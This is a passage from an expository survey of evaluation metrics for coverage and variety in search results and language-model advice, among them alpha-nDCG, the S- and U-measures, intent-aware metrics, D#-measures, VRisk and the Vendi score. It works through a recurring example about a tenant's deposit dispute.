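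Sakai and colleagues score missing content separately. They pool the sections of several summaries of the same results, rate how well each summary covers each pooled section, and give higher scores to summaries that cover them evenly. This needs no reference list, but as with pooling generally, an option missing from every summary doesn't lower any summary's score. Repetition could also distort the scores, because the method doesn't merge sections on the same subject. If A and B were the two summaries and each passage were a section, four of the nine pooled sections would be about the written demand. Sakai and colleagues have not yet published results, so it is not yet known whether the scores match people's preferences.

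### Discounting by the amount of text read

Another approach measures how much the person has read before reaching each option, instead of counting passages. *Click the search button and be happy* (Sakai, Kato and Song, 2011) does this for short texts with the *S-measure*. NTCIR used it in its 1CLICK task, where systems had to answer a query with one piece of text, in some cases only 140 characters long, instead of a list of links. Gienapp and colleagues' subsequent proposal to give less credit to later statements follows the same principle.

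The S-measure has a patience limit, L, which is the amount of text after which a reader gives up. An item loses value steadily as its position approaches L, and has none after that:

value of an item = weight × (1 − position ÷ L)

An item's position is where it ends, counted in characters from the start of the text. For example, if L is 500 characters, about a minute's reading in Japanese, an item that ends at character 125 keeps 75% of its value. The final score is the text's total, counting each item only once, divided by the total for an ideal text, which states every item in its shortest form, with the most important first.

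In the deposit example, suppose every passage in A and B is 100 words long, each passage's option counts at the end of the passage, and all options have equal weight. The ideal text has six options of ten words each. At a reading speed of 250 words a minute, the two patience limits below are three and six minutes.

| Answer | L = 750 words | L = 1,500 words |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.51 |
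| B without its repeats | 0.47 | 0.57 |

This solves two of the problems with alpha-nDCG. Moving a paragraph break no longer changes the score, and repetition always lowers it, because repetition adds nothing and delays whatever follows. However, researchers must now choose L instead of a cutoff, and the result still depends on that choice. A wins if readers give up before about 900 words, and B wins otherwise. But L describes readers, so researchers could estimate it by watching how people read advice, whereas a limit of three or six passages has no such basis.

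A worse problem with using the S-measure for advice is that it penalizes explanation. If Answer C has ten words per suggestion, it scores at least 0.80 with the shorter limit, even if all fourteen unsuitable suggestions come first. Answer A, which explains its three options, scores less than half that. The penalty made sense for a query about a celebrity on a phone screen, but a tenant probably gets more from a paragraph on how mediation works than from ten words. Evaluators could reduce the bias by counting an option from its first clear mention instead of the end of its passage. They would then have to record where each mention occurs, which a judge model can do by copying out the words.

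*Summaries, ranked retrieval and sessions* (Sakai and Dou, 2013) extended the idea to the *U-measure*, which works for anything a person reads while looking for information. It joins everything the person has read into one text, called a trailtext, and discounts each useful item by its position in that text. For web search, the trailtext might be two snippets from the results page, part of an article, and a snippet from a second search. For advice, it could include the tenant's follow-up questions and the replies. An option that appears only in the third reply would get some credit, but less than one in the first.

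Researchers can construct the trailtext by tracking people's eye or mouse movements, or by making assumptions about what people read. In his 2013 comparison, Sakai assumed that people read a 200-character snippet for each result and 20% of each relevant page. He set L to 132,000 characters, based on almost 22 million Bing sessions. These figures are for web search and would be no use for a chatbot's answer.

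The same comparison tested how often metrics agree with simpler ones, using 6,800 pairs of result lists from TREC's 2011 web track. In 1,299 pairs, alpha-nDCG and a version of the U-measure for queries with several intents gave different lists the higher score. Alpha-nDCG was consistent with subtopic recall in 89% of these pairs, and the U-measure in 79%. For precision, the share of results relevant to at least one intent, the figures were 49% and 76%. (A tie on the simpler metric counted as consistent with both.) So alpha-nDCG was better than the U-measure at identifying the list that covered more intents, but worse at identifying the one with more relevant results.

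### Scoring the documents behind a generated report

Alpha-nDCG is still in regular use, mostly to evaluate the search stage of systems that retrieve documents and then write a report from them. The items are documents, so nobody has to divide a text into items. Repetition also has a clear downside, because the writing model can take only a limited number of documents and a duplicate uses up some of that space.

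In *Search for Coverage*, Ju, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a search model to prefer documents that answer many parts of a request, and tested it with alpha-nDCG. In *FreshStack* (Thakur, Lin and colleagues, 2025), the nuggets come from accepted answers on Stack Overflow, a site for programming questions. For one set of questions, a combination of four search models found 71% of the nuggets within 20 documents, but the same results had an alpha-nDCG of only 0.32 for the first ten. A low alpha-nDCG therefore doesn't necessarily mean that much is missing.

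In CoverageBench, Samuel and colleagues make such tests larger by combining seven small collections. The collections contain 334 requests in total, though the smallest has only 19. Three had nuggets from TREC assessors. For two more, language models had already turned human-written summaries of news stories into lists of questions. For the sixth, the researchers took questions from conversations with a search system, removed those that repeated earlier ones or went off the subject, and used the rest as the list.

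The seventh collection, whose items are attributes of the documents, came from a test of fairness in search. Samuel and colleagues rewrote the original keywords as requests for variety in these attributes, such as an overview of architecture from different regions and periods. The best of six search set-ups had an alpha-nDCG of 0.12 on this collection, compared with 0.74 on the easiest one.

The results also show why it helps to report alpha-nDCG and subtopic recall together. On the conversation collection, one set-up found a larger share of the listed items in its first 20 documents than another (0.639 against 0.597) but had a slightly lower alpha-nDCG (0.429 against 0.437). It probably found the items later or repeated more of them. On the collection of report requests, reordering one system's results hardly changed ordinary nDCG (0.819 to 0.821) but lowered subtopic recall from 0.836 to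 0.786.

### Whether better documents lead to better coverage

A high score for the documents is only useful if the final text covers more too. *Beyond Relevance* (Samuel, Yates and colleagues, March 2026) tested whether it does, using 15 search set-ups and four systems that write reports from the results. One system searches with the original request only, one adds two queries of its own, and one writes ten queries. The fourth searches, looks for gaps in what it has found, and searches again. All four used a Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

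Samuel and colleagues scored each report by the share of nuggets it covered, counting a nugget only if the report cited a document that contained it. They then correlated these scores with the scores of the search results, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship and 0 is none. The table covers 19 requests for reports based on news in Chinese, Persian and Russian. For comparison, it includes ordinary nDCG based on whether each document is relevant.

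| How the system searches | Alpha-nDCG, by request | Relevance, by request | Alpha-nDCG, averages | Relevance, averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original request only | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Three queries | 0.35 | −0.01 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Ten queries | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.17 |
| Repeated rounds | 0.33 | −0.02 | 0.29 | 0.23 |

In the columns headed "by request", each request counts separately. Here alpha-nDCG is clearly the better predictor of the reports' coverage, though even a correlation of 0.56 accounts for only about 31% of the variation. These figures also combine all 19 requests. If some subjects are easy both to search for and to write about, that alone would produce a positive correlation, even if better documents made no difference to any report.

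The last two columns compare the 15 search set-ups by their average scores, which a developer would use to choose between them. Here the advantage of alpha-nDCG mostly disappears, and relevance does slightly better for the first two systems. Relevance also does as well or better for all three systems tested on a second collection of 55 shorter questions, with correlations of 0.69, 0.51 and 0.91, compared with 0.69, 0.40 and 0.87 for alpha-nDCG. Samuel and colleagues conclude that developers can use coverage scores for search results as an easier substitute for scoring whole reports. The correlations support using a search score to compare set-ups but give little reason to prefer alpha-nDCG.

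With only 15 set-ups, the averages are also imprecise. A correlation of 0.49 has a 95% interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.80, and one unusual result can change it a lot. On the shorter questions, for example, reports from one set-up covered 26% of the nuggets, while those from the other 14 covered between 51% and 62%. Without that set-up, the correlation would be 0.70 instead of 0.40.

The link is weakest for the system that searches repeatedly, probably because it can make up for poor results by searching again. With most set-ups, its reports still covered fewer nuggets than those of the system that wrote ten queries at the start.

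In a further test, a model used videos to write articles about major news events. Across ten search set-ups, the correlation between alpha-nDCG and the articles' coverage was −0.58. Coverage ranged only from 87% to 91%, so the negative sign may not mean much. Samuel and colleagues think the model already knew about the events from its training and used the videos mainly to check facts, since better search results went with more accurate articles.

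Advice about a deposit may be more like the videos than the foreign news. A model was probably trained on many pages about landlords and deposits, so it can suggest mediation when no retrieved page mentions it, or leave it out when several do. If the model answers without searching, there are no documents to score.

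## Intent-aware metrics, which weight options by how many people need them

Subtopic recall and alpha-nDCG give every option the same weight. An answer earns as much for naming the housing authority, which suits one sender in twenty best, as for naming the written demand, which suits about one in three. Intent-aware metrics give more credit for the options that more people need. The simplest is *weighted recall*, which adds up the shares of the options an answer names:

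Answer A = 0.35 + 0.20 + 0.20 = 0.75

Answer B = 0.35 + 0.20 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.75

B names four options and A names three, but both include the best option for three quarters of senders. Mediation, which only A names, suits as many senders as the tenants' union and the housing authority combined.

### Satisfying the average person at least once

Weighted recall treats every mention as a success. Agrawal, Gollapudi and colleagues (2009), in *Diversifying Search Results*, allowed for results that fail. They start with the probability that someone who types a query has each intent. They then give each document a *quality value* for each intent, from 0 to 1, which is roughly the chance that the document satisfies a person with that intent. The goal is to maximize the chance that the average user finds at least one useful result:

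chance of satisfaction = sum over intents of share × (1 − chance that every document fails)

Intent-aware metrics are calculated on the assumption that documents on the same intent fail independently, so if two documents each have a quality of 0.5, the chance that both fail is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25.

Their example is the query "Flash", which could mean Adobe's Flash player, the hero Flash Gordon or a village in Great Britain. If 60% of people are interested in technology, a proportional page of ten results would have six about the player. But after the official Adobe site, the other five add little. Suppose every page has a quality of 0.9, meaning a 90% chance of satisfying someone with the intent it covers. A second page about the player can help only the 10% of those people whom the first didn't satisfy, so it adds 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.054. The first page for an intent that 10% of people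 have adds more, 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.09.

For the deposit, suppose each passage has a 0.5 chance of satisfying a sender whom its option suits best. Answer A scores 0.75 × 0.5, or 0.375. All three of B's passages on the written demand fail with a probability of 0.5³, or 0.125, so its score is:

0.35 × 0.875 + 0.40 × 0.5 = 0.51

B's lead comes entirely from its two repeats, which count as extra chances to satisfy the same people. An answer with one passage on each of the six options scores 0.50, slightly less than B. The highest possible score for six passages is 0.59, from an answer with two passages on the demand, three on mediation and court, and one on the tenants' union. That answer has none on the housing authority or dropping the matter.

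Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge this effect, writing that if the results don't satisfy the dominant intent well enough, more documents about it may crowd out other intents altogether. The incentive to repeat is strongest when passages are poor. If passage quality were above about 0.86, a passage on even the rarest option on the deposit list would add more than a second passage on the demand.

Giving people one useful result may also be too low a target for advice. Agrawal and colleagues note that people looking for opinions on a product need several results, which would require a different formula. Similarly, a tenant can't choose between court and mediation after hearing about only one of them.

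### Scoring each intent separately

Agrawal and colleagues also proposed a way to turn any existing metric into an intent-aware one. Evaluators score the results once for each intent, as if everyone had that intent, and then average the scores, weighting each by the share of people who have the intent. In their example, 70% of people have one intent and 30% have another. The results have an nDCG of 0.740 for the first group and 0.661 for the second, so the intent-aware version, NDCG-IA, is 0.7 × 0.740 + 0.3 × 0.661, or 0.716. A perfect score is usually impossible because no single order is ideal for every intent.

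Averaging a metric over intents doesn't necessarily reward variety. Takehi, Diaz and Sakai (2025) prove in *Diversification as Risk Minimization* that for metrics that add up the value of each document, this gives the same score as using each document's average relevance. The best ranking then puts the documents with the highest average relevance first, however much they repeat each other.

Metrics that aren't simple sums can have the same problem. Takehi and colleagues imagine a query with two intents, held by 51% and 49% of people, and two perfect pages for each. If the results have room for only two pages, showing both pages for the larger group gives an NDCG-IA of 0.510, even though they are useless to the other 49%, while showing one page for each group gives 0.502. (Their table prints 0.600 for the first case, which doesn't match the 51% share.)

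### ERR-IA and its credit for repetition

*Expected reciprocal rank*, or ERR, does reduce the credit for repetition. It assumes that people read from the top and stop at the first document that satisfies them. If that is the third document, the score is 1/3, and ERR averages over all the places where a person might stop. ERR-IA is the intent-aware version, and TREC used it as an official measure of diversity. If every passage has the same quality and covers one option, then:

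credit for a passage = share × quality × (1 − quality)^r ÷ rank

Here, r is the number of earlier passages on the same option. *When Greedy Is Sorting* (2026) presents ERR-IA alongside alpha-nDCG. Both metrics penalize repetition in the same form, but ERR-IA uses quality where alpha-nDCG uses alpha. The original alpha-nDCG also does not weight options by their shares, and it discounts lower ranks less steeply than ERR-IA, in which the passage ranked sixth keeps only a sixth of its value.

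The next table compares five possible answers, again with a quality of 0.5.

| Answer | Weighted recall | Chance of satisfaction | ERR-IA |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| B | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| One passage on each of the six options | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.29 |
| One passage on each option except the written demand | 0.65 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Six passages on the written demand | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.24 |

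The problem is clearest in the last two rows, where an answer that names five options, including the best one for 65% of senders, has a lower ERR-IA than an answer that proposes the same letter six times. The five-option answer is also slightly less likely to satisfy the average sender, if we accept that six passages on one letter are six independent chances.

Leelanupab, Zuccon and Jose (2013), in *Is Intent-Aware Expected Reciprocal Rank Sufficient to Evaluate Diversity?*, found the same fault in search results, concluding that ERR-IA gives too much importance to redundant documents and too little to covering the intents. Yu, Jatowt and colleagues (2017), in *An In-depth Study on Diversity Evaluation*, report that this happened for 134 of 148 TREC queries. Amigó, Spina and Carrillo-de-Albornoz (2018), in *An Axiomatic Analysis of Diversity Evaluation Metrics*, instead describe the case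 against ERR-IA as an extreme situation. These descriptions may be compatible, since a query can allow a bad comparison that real search engines seldom produce.

Amigó and colleagues also give a reason to prefer ERR-IA to other intent-aware metrics. They checked metrics against ten formal requirements, one of which is that a document should add more to the score when the results have covered its intent less often. ERR-IA meets this requirement, unlike NDCG-IA. None of the existing metrics met all ten.

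Leelanupab and colleagues argue that a measure should assess coverage first and redundancy second. Under that rule, A and B tie on weighted recall, and A ranks higher because it repeats nothing.

### D#-measures, which add recall back in

Another solution is to make coverage a separate part of the score. Sakai and Song (2011), in *Evaluating Diversified Search Results Using Per-Intent Graded Relevance*, did this with the D#-measures (pronounced "D-sharp"), and NTCIR used one of them to rank systems in its first test of diversified search. Sakai (2013), in *Web Search Evaluation with Informational and Navigational Intents*, describes the calculation:

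1. Assessors grade how relevant each document is to each intent, instead of giving a yes or a no.
2. The document's *global gain* is the sum of share × grade over all the intents.
3. D-nDCG adds up the global gains with the usual discount for rank, then divides by the total for an ideal list.
4. The final score, D#-nDCG, is usually the plain average of D-nDCG and subtopic recall.

Unlike NDCG-IA, D-nDCG uses a single ideal list for everyone, so an answer doesn't have to satisfy several conflicting ideals. But D-nDCG doesn't penalize repetition. A language model can write any number of passages on the written demand, and that option has the largest share, so in the ideal six-passage answer all six passages are about the written demand.

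| Answer | Subtopic recall | D-nDCG | D#-nDCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.67 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| One passage on each of the six options | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.79 |
| One passage on each option except the written demand | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Six passages on the written demand | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.58 |

Adding recall puts the complete answer first and moves the answer with five options above the one with six copies of the letter. The answer with six copies still scores higher than Answer A, partly because A is half as long. Sakai reports that how the two parts of the score are weighted makes little difference in search, where they are highly correlated. For generated advice they can move in opposite directions, so it seems better to report them separately.

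### When a second passage explains instead of repeating

A second passage on the same option sometimes deserves credit, for example if it contains a draft of the demand letter. But if it only repeats "put it in writing", it won't help someone who has already tried that. Both passages then fail for the same reason, so the assumption that passages fail independently is hard to defend.

Sakai similarly distinguishes *navigational* intents, for which a person needs one particular page, from *informational* intents, for which several pages may help. He proposes a version of the D#-measures that gives no credit for a second page on a navigational intent. Options in advice differ in a similar way. One clear mention of dropping the matter is probably enough, but a tenant going to court may need separate passages on the fee, the form and the evidence. However, a label for each option can't show whether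 a particular passage adds anything.

Yu and colleagues point out that ERR-IA and alpha-nDCG can't distinguish an exact duplicate from a page about a new side of the same intent. They divide each intent into aspects, so that "Harry Potter film" has its own list, including the cast and the music. They score the results on each list and take the weighted average. A search engine's results covered an average of 33% of the aspects within each intent for one query and 73% for another, but ERR-IA was higher for the first (0.55 against 0.41). Scores for different queries aren't strictly comparable, but the first query's results were more repetitive.

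Suppose each option for the deposit has three parts: what it involves, how to do it and what can go wrong. If every passage covers one part, Answer A scores 0.75 × 1/3, or 0.25. Answer B also scores 0.25 if its three passages on the demand all cover the same part. If each covers a different part, Answer B scores 0.35 × 1 + 0.40 × 1/3, or 0.48.

Writing a second list for every option takes a lot of work. A quicker method is to give one quality value to everything an answer says about an option. If B's passages on the demand only repeat each other, their combined quality stays at 0.5, and B ties with A at 0.375. If a draft letter raises the quality to 0.7, B scores 0.35 × 0.7 + 0.40 × 0.5, or 0.445. The method can also score Answer C, which names every option but gives each a single line. If each line has a quality of 0.1, C scores 0.10.

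### What the weights could mean

In search, a weight has a fairly clear meaning. It estimates how many of the people who typed "jaguar" want the car and how many want the animal. When one person asks for advice, the weight of an option could mean at least three different things:

- *Popularity* is the share of people who choose the option.
- *Suitability* is the share of people for whom it is the best option, as in the table of shares for the deposit.
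- *Expected benefit* is how much people gain on average from hearing about it.

The invented figures below show how far these can differ. We estimate the benefit of including an option by multiplying the share of senders it suits best by what each of them would lose if the answer left it out.

| Option | Share who try it | Share it suits best | Loss to each of those senders if omitted | Expected benefit per sender |
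|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Written demand | 0.60 | 0.35 | £50 | £17.50 |
| (e) Housing authority | 0.02 | 0.05 | £800 | £40.00 |
| (f) Drop the matter | 0.25 | 0.05 | £100 | £5.00 |

Omitting the written demand causes little loss because most tenants would think of writing to the landlord anyway. Omitting the housing authority causes a large loss because the few people who need it may have no other remedy and may never have heard of it. The housing authority is the least important of the three options by popularity, but it has the largest expected benefit. Of the three weightings, expected benefit is probably the closest to what an adviser should care about, though it is also the hardest to estimate.

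Popularity is the easiest weight to measure, from search logs or from what people say they did, but it rewards a model for telling people what they already know. It can also be circular. If chatbots seldom mention the housing authority, fewer tenants will complain to it, and the omission will count for even less in the next set of weights.

Circularity also arises when a system helps set the weights used to score it. In the first experiment by Agrawal and colleagues, the same classifier supplied the intent probabilities for their ranking method and the metrics that compared it with three commercial search engines. As a check, they asked crowd workers, seven for each of 200 queries, to choose among the three meanings that the classifier had rated most likely. The workers disagreed about the meaning of more than 70% of the queries. With weights based on their choices, the method still scored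 higher than a commercial engine on the first five results, but only by 0.869 to 0.860. Evaluators of advice should likewise not take weights from a model they are testing.

When the shares add up to 1, each tenant also counts toward only one option. Some tenants should try several options in turn, so the shares understate how many people need to hear about the other options.

### How details in the request change the weights

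The shares describe everyone who might send the message. Most real messages contain details that make some options more suitable and others less so.

Suppose the tenant adds, "I can't face dealing with him on my own." Perhaps 60% of the senders best served by a tenants' union or legal aid would write something like this, compared with 10% of the others. Bayes' rule gives the new share for the tenants' union:

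0.15 × 0.6 ÷ (0.15 × 0.6 + 0.85 × 0.1) = 0.51

The other options share the remaining 0.49 in the same proportions as before. Both answers previously had a weighted recall of 0.75. Because of one sentence in the request, the score falls to 0.43 for Answer A, which doesn't mention the union, and rises to 0.86 for Answer B.

If evaluators use the general weights for every version of the request, a model gets no extra credit for noticing such details. A model that gives everyone the same three popular options would score 0.75 each time. Evaluators need new weights for each detailed request, and sometimes a new list, because a detail can make an option unsound. They could ask housing advisers to choose the best option for each version and weight each option by the share of advisers who choose it, though this measures the advisers' opinions rather than what works.

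### People with rare needs

When options are weighted by how many people they suit, leaving out a rare one lowers the score only slightly. An answer that mentions neither the housing authority nor dropping the matter can still have a weighted recall of 0.90. If a model gives that answer to everyone, it leaves out the best option for one sender in ten, and a reader who sees only the high average would miss this.

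Takehi and colleagues propose *VRisk*, which measures how far results fall short, on average, for the people they serve worst. Evaluators choose what fraction of people to include, such as the worst-served 10%. We can apply VRisk to the worst-served half of the tenants by measuring the shortfall as the chance that an answer fails to satisfy a tenant, with each passage's quality set to 0.5.

| Answer | Chance of satisfying the average sender | Chance of failing the worst-served half |
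|---|---|---|
| A | 0.38 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.51 | 0.75 |
| One passage on each of the six options | 0.50 | 0.50 |

B's extra passages on the written demand help only the people B already served best, so they don't raise its score in the last column. The answer with all six options is now clearly ahead.

A stricter rule would consider only the worst-served intent. Takehi and colleagues reject this because it would make the results worse for nearly everyone to serve an intent that one person in a million has. Applied to advice, the rule would push models to mention every remote possibility.

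They also designed a method that reorders search results to reduce VRisk. In the best case, with 25 results per query, it reduced the shortfall for the worst-served 10% by 33% and lowered average relevance by only 2%. The improvement in VRisk is unsurprising, since they designed the method for that purpose, but the small loss of relevance is encouraging. When the researchers added random errors to the intent probabilities, the shortfall grew for every method they tested, but theirs still had the smallest. Tolerating such errors matters for advice because the weights will often be rough guesses.

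VRisk adds almost nothing to weighted recall when evaluators record only whether the answer includes each option. Every sender whose best option is missing then counts as a complete failure, so the result depends only on how many such senders there are. VRisk is more useful when evaluators also rate how well the answer presents each option.

### Equal or unequal weights

OvertonBench, which measures whether groups of people feel that an answer represents their views, reports one score that counts every group equally and another that weights each group by its size. Poole-Dayan and colleagues illustrate the difference with their question on gun control, which had six groups. An answer that satisfied only the group that wants stricter laws (about 61% of participants) and a group with a mixed position (about 5%) would score 2/6, or 0.33, with equal weights and about 0.66 with weights by size.

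Poole-Dayan and colleagues introduced the weighted version for questions with many rare viewpoints, where leaving out a very rare one should lower the score less than leaving out a common one. Weighting also reduces the effect of the tiny groups their method sometimes produced. The answers about conversion therapy that scored 0.15 with equal weights would score about 0.82 with unequal weights.

The eight models averaged 0.39 with equal weights and 0.48 with unequal weights. But answers that satisfied only the largest group on each question would score 0.524 with unequal weights, higher than every model except DeepSeek V3. With equal weights, answers that satisfied one group per question would score well below every model. So a high weighted score doesn't show that a model presents several views, because a model can get one by always siding with the majority.

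Weights also reduce the effect of how finely the author divides the list of options. With equal weights, splitting court into three routes put an answer about those routes ahead of one with the written demand and mediation. If the three routes share court's weight of 0.20, the first answer scores 0.20 and the second scores 0.55, whether or not court is split.

Equal weights are still the better default for checking whether advice is complete. They require no estimates of what people want, and they give full credit for rare options, which are often the ones a person is least likely to think of alone. A weighted score is a useful addition when there is good evidence about who each option suits. If a model scores much higher with weights than without, it is probably leaving out rarer options, and evaluators should check which ones.

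## Measuring variety without a list of options

Reference lists take a lot of work to write, and no list is complete. Without one, researchers can compare the passages within an answer, or compare several answers to the same request. This measures *variety*, or how much the texts differ, instead of coverage.

### Rewarding text that differs from earlier text

An early method of this kind is *maximal marginal relevance*, or MMR, which Carbonell and Goldstein proposed in 1998 for choosing which search result to show next. Zhai and colleagues describe the formula:

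value of a document = λ × relevance − (1 − λ) × highest similarity to any document already shown

Here λ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much relevance matters compared with novelty. Suppose a search engine has shown the tenant a page about the written demand and has three candidates for the second result. The relevance and similarity scores are invented.

| Candidate page | Relevance | Similarity to first page | Value if λ = 0.5 | Value if λ = 0.9 |
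|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another page on the written demand | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.73 |
| Mediation | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Withholding rent | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.53 |

With λ at 0.5, the engine picks the unsuitable page on withholding rent, because that page is the least like the first. With λ at 0.9, it picks another page about the same letter as the first. It picks the page on mediation only if λ is between about 0.67 and 0.71.

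MMR also needs a way to measure similarity. Zhai and colleagues compared how often each word occurs in the new document and in the earlier ones. They tested two novelty scores. One was *KL divergence*, which is high when the new document often uses words that are rare in the earlier ones:

novelty = sum over words of (frequency in new text) × log(frequency in new text ÷ frequency in old text)

The other score treats the new document as a mixture of words from the earlier documents and words from general English. The document's novelty is the estimated share from general English. When the researchers reordered relevant documents, this score worked best, while KL divergence generally did worse than ranking by relevance alone.

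Word-based scores can easily count a paraphrase as a new option, because two phrasings of the same advice, such as "put it in writing" and "send him a letter", may have no words in common. Zhai and colleagues also warn that a document could rank high by repeating an earlier one and adding a lot of new but irrelevant text.

They also tested how much a list would help by giving a search system the assessors' descriptions of the subtopics. Its average subtopic precision was 0.416, compared with 0.344 for the best system without them, which only added words to the query and didn't measure novelty.

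### Average distance and the Vendi score

Most newer measures compare embeddings instead of words. The most common one averages the *cosine similarity* of every pair of texts, which is 1 when their embeddings point in the same direction and around 0 when the texts are unrelated. A low average means high variety.

Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, point out that this average becomes less sensitive as variety increases. Their alternative, the *Vendi score*, estimates how many completely different items a collection is equivalent to. Evaluators calculate it in three steps:

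1. They make a table of the similarity between every pair of the n items, with 1 for each item's similarity to itself.
2. They divide the table by n and find its *eigenvalues*, n numbers that add up to 1 and show how the variation is spread over separate directions.
3. They combine the eigenvalues, written v below, into one number:

Vendi score = exp(−sum of v × ln v)

If an answer has four passages on four completely different options, each eigenvalue is 1/4. The sum is −ln 4, so the score is 4. If all four passages are identical, the eigenvalues are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the score is 1.

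The next table compares the two measures for collections split into groups of equal size, where items are identical within a group and completely different between groups.

| Number of groups | Average dissimilarity | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 4 |
| 8 | 0.875 | 8 |

Suppose evaluators use a judge model to identify pairs of passages in the deposit answers that propose the same option, and set the similarity to 1 for those pairs and 0 for all others. Answer A scores 3. Answer B names four options but scores only 3.46, because half its passages are about one of them. If the twenty suggestions in Answer C are all different, C scores 20, even though fourteen are unsuitable. Friedman and Dieng say evaluators should use the score alongside a measure of quality.

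With embeddings, the score is a less exact count of options, because different pieces of advice about one deposit have a lot in common. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) measured the similarity between answers to the same request that used clearly different ideas, such as comparing time to a river and to a thief. The median similarity was 0.70 to 0.72. If four different options all have a similarity of 0.7 to each other, their Vendi score is 2.18 instead of 4. Four rewordings of one option with a similarity of 0.85 score 1.61 instead of 1. The four different options still score higher than the four rewordings, but neither score matches the actual number of options.

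In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 measures of diversity, partly on sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences. They varied the number of topics, how evenly the sentences were spread across them, or how different the topics were, and checked whether each measure ranked the sets correctly. The best measure, graph entropy, had an average rank correlation of 0.88 with the correct order, and the Vendi score had 0.77. Su and colleagues advise against average distance, which did worse than several alternatives. No measure responded to only one of the three properties, and some results changed with the embedding model. An answer with six passages is also very different from a set of 10,000 sentences, so graph entropy may not be the best measure for advice.

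### NoveltyBench and counts of distinct answers

Another method is to sort answers into groups and count the groups. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) does this for 1,100 requests with many reasonable answers, such as "What's the best car to get in 2023?" Each of 20 models was asked the same question ten times, starting afresh each time. Two answers count as different if someone who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. This is closer to the idea of an option than embedding distance is, because changing the tone or the names doesn't make a new answer.

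A small trained classifier decides whether two answers belong in the same group. It agreed with people on 79% of 100 test pairs, which may not be accurate enough for counting groups. Suppose there are already three groups and the next answer belongs to none of them. The answer starts a new group only if the classifier gets all three comparisons right. If it gets each one right 79% of the time and its errors are independent, that happens only 49% of the time (0.79³).

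Zhang and colleagues also combine variety with quality. A reward model, which predicts how much people will like an answer, supplies a quality rating that they convert to a scale from 1 to 10. Repeated answers get zero. Later answers count for less because the score assumes that, after each answer, a person has an 80% chance of asking for another:

utility = sum of (0.8^(i − 1) × quality of answer i, if it is new) ÷ sum of 0.8^(i − 1)

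Ten copies of a perfect answer have a utility of 2.24.

| Model | Distinct answers out of 10 | Utility out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |

Llama 3.2 1B gave the most distinct answers of the 20 models, but its utility was lower than GPT-4o's, so many of its answers must have been poor. These models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones.

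### What variety scores miss

Wording can vary a lot while the ideas stay almost the same. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for metaphors on 12 topics, first with a plain request and then with reworded ones. Telling the model it was a poet known for startling imagery raised the *effective rank* of the pooled answers, a close relative of the Vendi score, from 43.7 to 120.2. But the effective number of ideas, based on a language model's label for the main idea in each answer, rose only from 3.34 to 3.99, which could easily be chance. The labels are also uncertain, because the labelling model couldn't classify 20% of the original answers and about 40% of the answers to the strongest rewordings. The most common idea did become less dominant, so the rewording may have changed the ideas as well as the vocabulary.

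A measure applied to finished text can also miss real differences in ideas when the wording is similar. In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), people who worked in their native language came up with more varied ideas, but the advantage was no longer clear when the comparison also included explanations that AI had polished. The polishing made the wording more alike.

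Even a perfect count of options wouldn't show which ones are missing. An answer with one passage on every option except mediation has a Vendi score of 5, while Answer A has a score of 3, but only Answer A would help the one sender in five whom mediation suits best. A variety score can't detect this omission because its calculation doesn't refer to mediation.

### Variety within one answer and across repeated answers

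Another problem is that the same measure can describe two different things. Evaluators can compare the passages within an answer, or they can ask a model the same question many times and compare the answers. Suppose three chatbots answer the tenant's question in different ways:

| Chatbot | Vendi score within an answer | Vendi score across answers | Options one tenant sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the same six options | 6 | 1 | 6 |
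| Gives one of the six options at random | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Always gives the written demand | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first chatbot is the most repetitive across answers but the most useful to a tenant who asks once. The second gives different advice to different tenants, but no tenant can compare the options. The first looks as bad as the third if we judge them only by variety across answers.

In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) found that training could shift variety from across separate answers to within a single answer. They compared the base version of Llama 2 7B, which had learned only to predict text, with the chat version, which had also received *alignment training* to make its answers more helpful. They used 434 questions on disputed subjects and 50 from a set that included requests for suggestions and advice.

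On the second set, the average vocabulary overlap between repeated answers rose from 0.11 for the base model to 0.34 for the chat model, and the average length rose from 149 words to 552. On the disputed questions, the base model mostly answered yes or no, while the chat model more often gave both sides. When a base answer contained something the chat answer lacked, GPT-4 tended to rate the base answer as unhelpful. Lake and colleagues concluded that alignment had largely removed poor content and collected useful content into single, longer answers.

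This evidence comes from a 7-billion-parameter model from 2023, and GPT-4 made the main judgments. Longer answers may also explain some of the increase in overlap, since they have more chances to share common words. In the conference version of *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake and colleagues call for separate measures of variety in meaning and in wording.

Schaeffer and colleagues found a similar difference among newer models. When they asked for a metaphor about time, 132 of the 750 answers offered several to choose from, and most of these came from five of the 15 models. The effective number of different comparisons, such as time as a river or a sculptor, was 6.23 for all the answers but 1.86 for those that gave just one metaphor. Most of the variety therefore came from a few models that offered several options.

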